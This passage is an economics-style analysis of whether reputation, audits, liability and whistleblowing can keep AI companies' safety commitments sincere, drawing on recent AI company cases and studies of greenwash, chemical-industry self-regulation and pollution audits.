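| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (2026) | Yes | The refusal, but not how the military used Claude | A contract worth up to $200 million, and the threat of far larger losses | Users, press, politicians, courts | Claude kept growing, for mixed reasons | Anthropic held firm; OpenAI amended its own deal |
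| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (2026) | Yes | The wording, but not Anthropic's judgments about its models | Little | Specialists, some press | Among specialists | No, though a six-week delay came later |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Yes | Few of the claims at the time | Lost sales | Security experts, press, officials | Yes, as later incidents supported the warning | Anthropic later sold a version with more safeguards |
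| OpenAI pledges computing power to safety (2023) | The pledge, but not the reported shortfall | No | Jan Leike's resignation, and later evidence for lawsuits | Staff, press, then states | In court | No; OpenAI dissolved the team |
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | Only after a leak | Yes, from documents | Little | Staff, press | Long enough | Yes, within about a week |
| ChatGPT and users' suicides (2025–26) | Mostly after families sued | Partly, from chat logs | Dozens of private lawsuits and nine by states | Families, states, press | Yes | Yes, especially for teenagers |
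| DeepSeek's privacy and weak safeguards (2025) | Yes, once researchers tested them | Largely | Bans on government devices; two months without new downloads in South Korea | Governments | Until April in South Korea | Yes, on privacy |
| Sora's use of people's likenesses (2025) | Yes | Yes | Some of the app's appeal | Estates, actors, studios | Until OpenAI changed its rules | Yes, within three weeks |
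| Grok's sexualised images (2025–26) | Yes | Yes | Investigations and temporary blocks in three countries | Regulators, press | Among regulators | Partly |

Companies changed their conduct in six of the nine cases, counting OpenAI's amended contract. Each time, the objectors wanted something specific. For example, OpenAI could release former employees from an agreement, or stop making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., without losing much money or slowing its research. The objectors usually also had leverage, such as a regulator's power to block an app or a researcher's freedom to work elsewhere.

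OpenAI's Pentagon contract is the main exception. The company amended it within three days, although no court or regulator had told it to. Users were deleting ChatGPT that weekend, a competitor had just refused similar terms, and critics could explain the problem in a sentence, which is a rare combination.

Anyone could compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's pause pledge and see the broken promise, and journalists did, but the company hasn't restored the pledge. Restoring it could one day lose Anthropic its lead over competitors. None of the six changes required a company to delay a powerful model, though Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay comes closest.

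These cases are a biased sample because they all made the news. If a company tested a model properly because it feared a scandal, there was no scandal to report.

### When pretending pays

Suppose a real commitment costs a company *c*, the appearance of one costs *a*, and both earn it the same goodwill, *G*. Someone exposes a pretender with probability *p*, and the pretender then loses *L*. A sincere company ends up with *G* − *c*, while a pretender can expect *G* − *a* − *pL*. The real commitment pays better only if

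*c* − *a* < *pL*.

If *c* is 10, *a* is 2 and *L* is 40, pretending saves 8, so *p* must exceed 8/40, or 0.2. A sincere company may also publish its bad results. If the resulting headlines lose it a further 6, pretending saves 14 and *p* must exceed 14/40, or 0.35.

This fits the table fairly well. OpenAI lost almost nothing by giving up the exit agreements, so even a small threat was enough to make it do so. Keeping a promise to delay a leading model could cost a company months of sales, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the company had misjudged whether a delay was necessary.

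Goodwill drops out of the formula because both companies receive it. If the public starts to admire safety more, pretenders gain as much as sincere companies, unless exposure would also take that admiration away, which would raise *L*. But goodwill does affect whether a company makes any commitment. If *G* is only 5, a real commitment that costs 10 is never worth making, however good the inspectors are. If better detection then pushes *p* above 0.075, pretending isn't worth it either, and the company does best to promise nothing.

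The model leaves out several factors, including that critics sometimes wrongly accuse sincere companies. If that happens to 10% of them and costs each the same 40, *p* must exceed 0.3 instead of 0.2. Real safety work may also prevent accidents that the company would have paid for. If it saves the company 4 and there are no false accusations, *p* only has to exceed 0.1. Companies can also do half of what they promised, and some executives would keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it. The numbers are invented, and *p* and *L* would be very hard to measure for a real AI company.

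### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which it earns a good reputation and competitors copy its safeguards so that they don't look worse. This is part of their explanation for why Anthropic builds AI even though, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well.

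Safety policies did spread after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) credits all three companies with the new step of naming dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons, at which they said they would withhold or restrict a model.

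But the companies may have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a second summit in Seoul, held the same month Google DeepMind released its own. Either explanation would produce much the same order of publication.

A better argument for the race to the top is that the early policies gave lawmakers something to copy. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Such laws can bind companies that don't care about their reputation.

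Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race they now use as an excuse. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he told Axios, the race "might not have escalated", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. It's difficult to know what laws would have passed with the companies' support, but he does identify a weakness in the argument. A company that wants its competitors to copy its safeguards can lobby for a law requiring them, which is much more reliable than reputational pressure.

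Companies can also copy each other's weaker promises. The AI Downside describes a clause, much like Anthropic's old escape clause, that lets a company lower its safety standards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. By July 2026, four companies had weakened or voided promises to pause. OpenAI's amended contract is the only fairly clear case in the table of one company's stand improving a competitor's conduct.

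### Do buyers pay for a good name?

Economists argue more generally that reputation can keep sellers honest. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) studied sellers whose customers learn a product's quality only after buying it. A seller with a good reputation can cut quality, charge the usual price one last time and leave the market. Staying honest is more profitable than this only if customers pay honest sellers more than the product costs to make.

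Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, the worst legal one costs 2, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Cheating saves the company 8, but only once. A premium of 0.8 in every future period is worth 0.8/0.1, or 8, today, so 10.80 is the lowest price at which honesty is as profitable as cheating.

The premium has to be larger when customers often fail to notice a product's true quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something they may not detect even after purchase. If customers miss the true quality with probability *m* each period, the premium becomes *r*/(1 − *m*) times the saving from cheating, where *r* is the interest rate. When they miss it nine times in ten, the premium rises from 0.8 to 8 and the price from 10.80 to 18. If they never notice, as with a pure credence good, no price is high enough to deter cheating.

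AI customers don't seem to be paying anything like that for safety. Businesses choose mostly on coding ability and price, and many people use chatbots for free. An AI company might benefit in another way, for example by hiring researchers who accept lower pay to work somewhere careful. Anthropic's good record of keeping staff is consistent with this, but the rising value of employees' shares could also explain it.

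Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. A company that expects the most important AI models to arrive within three years may think any reward for safety would come too late.

Shapiro also found that a minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep sellers honest, because a cheat can't cut quality as far. If the law made every seller spend at least 6, cheating would save 4 instead of 8 and the premium would halve. In the payoff model, the same law would raise *a* from 2 to 6, so *p* would only have to exceed 0.1. Customers who wanted the cheapest product could no longer buy it, which resembles David Sacks's complaint about startups.

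### Half-truths and public fights

A company can mislead people without lying. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that people think too well of it. They describe a US government programme that let electric utilities choose which projects to report. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported cuts in greenhouse gases while their actual emissions rose and those of utilities outside the programme fell.

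AI companies also decide which safety tests to publish, so a company can be safety-washing even if every result it publishes is accurate.

Punishing half-truths can lead some companies to disclose less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist investigates companies that report good news and penalizes those that hid bad news. More pressure from the activist deters greenwash. It also leads companies with poor expected records to disclose more, because admitting a failure that people already expected does little harm. But companies with good expected records may stop disclosing altogether, because reporting a success barely improves their image and exposes them to a possible penalty.

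Activists also get angrier at companies that claim to be good. BP publicised its efforts on global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit gave it a mock award for greenwash. Exxon, then among the loudest climate change sceptics, attracted less of their attention. Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the AI Safety Index at the time, drew similar criticism on November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement", whose signatories attacked the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and what the center called its reckless attempt to build self-improving AI.

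The signatories may have been fair, since a leading company's conduct matters more than a straggler's, and a company can get a better safety grade than its competitors without being safe. Even so, an executive at another company could reasonably conclude that it is wiser to claim less about safety.

Companies also improve their reputations through fights that people can follow. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms helped make Claude the top app in the country, while loosening its pause pledge the same week did it very little harm. A company that wanted the most goodwill for its money might learn to pick a fight with an unpopular opponent and spend less on testing. Anthropic risked too much for that to explain its own refusal, but a competitor could pick a less risky fight.

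Partisanship reduces the damage to a company's reputation when its safety commitments are exposed as insincere. People who like a company because Trump attacked it may forgive a broken promise, and people who already disliked it have no good opinion to lose. The effect has limits, though, because most of the attorneys general suing OpenAI belong to the party whose voters like the company better.

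### Shared blame

When people can't tell companies apart, they blame the whole industry for what one of them does wrong. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called the reputation these companies share a "reputation commons", like a common pasture that any one farmer can ruin for the rest.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company in the American chemical industry affected other companies' share prices over the following five days. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, it cut their value by 1.1%. The effect became negligible after the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of conduct for its members, in 1989. Barnett and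 King found no sign that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal.

The programme helped companies that hadn't joined it. Accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before, but members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data from the same industry and found evidence that companies took part to maintain a shared benefit rather than to get one reserved for participants. A careless company could therefore stay out and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

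Investors' fears faded while Responsible Care had no measurable effect on pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, adjusting for the kinds of companies that joined. Members' plants didn't reduce their pollution relative to similar plants outside the programme. In some of the estimates, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to the others'. Until 2002 the programme had no outside certification, and it didn't penalize members who failed to follow the code. Members may still have become better at handling accidents, which are separate from routine pollution.

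AI companies have begun acting together too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were discussing joint steps, two weeks before companies signed the voluntary agreement at the White House. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The chemical industry's experience is good reason to ask who will certify the results and what happens to a company that fails.

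It's less clear how far blame spreads among AI companies. In February, online opinion of OpenAI fell, but opinion of Anthropic improved. People could easily distinguish between the two because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI had made a deal. They will find it harder to do so when AI agents break into computer systems, since both companies' models did that last summer. Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

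A very serious accident would probably hurt every AI company. If competitors bore half the damage, a pretender's loss in the payoff model would fall from 40 to 20, and *p* would have to exceed 0.4. A sincere company that also suffered for its disclosures would need *p* to exceed 0.7.

### Making pretence easier to expose

Audits are the most direct way to raise *p*, but only if auditors have a reason to tell the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only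 about one violator in eight, which would make *p* about 0.12, too low to deter pretending in the example above.

The researchers then randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new auditing system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, so the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. Engineers also repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus.

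Duflo and colleagues report that auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken a limit. Some of the same auditors were also working under the old system at the time and reported less truthfully there, so the improvement came from the rules rather than the people. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for the dirtiest plants, so exposure worked partly because it led to a large loss. The state adopted the reforms in 2015.

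AI companies still mostly choose their own auditors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. This improves on self-reporting, but Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. A system closer to Gujarat's would tax AI companies to fund a pool of auditors, have a regulator assign them, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. It would need more qualified auditors than currently exist.

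Liability makes exposure more expensive, and evidence from polluters suggests that reputational damage is a poor substitute for liability. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

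A likely reason is that the people who breathe a factory's smoke usually aren't its customers. Most of the women in Grok's images weren't xAI's customers either, and most victims of an AI-assisted bioweapon wouldn't be customers of the company that made the AI. Reputation should work better when a company harms its own customers.

Legal penalties also have to be large enough to affect companies' decisions. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If proper testing cost a company $8 million more than only appearing to test, even a guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't make proper testing worthwhile. Bad publicity or further lawsuits would have to make up the difference.

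Compulsory reporting also helps. Federal law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, so researchers could find out whether the programme worked. In the payoff model, making every AI company report serious incidents could remove much of the extra cost of 6 and bring the necessary *p* back towards 0.2. Public attention still matters once the figures are out. An LSE article (2016) describes research in which scrutiny from civil society and the spread of transparency norms affected how selectively companies disclosed their environmental damage.

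Aviation also protects people who admit mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Confidential reports let engineers learn about near misses that nobody would otherwise mention, but they can't help customers choose between companies. AI may need public reports for serious incidents and confidential ones for the rest.

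Some facts, such as OpenAI's exit agreements, come out only because an employee reveals them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. The government is often the victim of health care fraud, and people who expose fraud against it can claim a share of the money it recovers.

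SB-53 protects AI employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't give them a share of any fine. Even a generous share might not cover their losses. A fifth of a $1 million fine is $200,000, and many researchers at a leading AI company could lose far more than that if their warning lowered the value of their stock.
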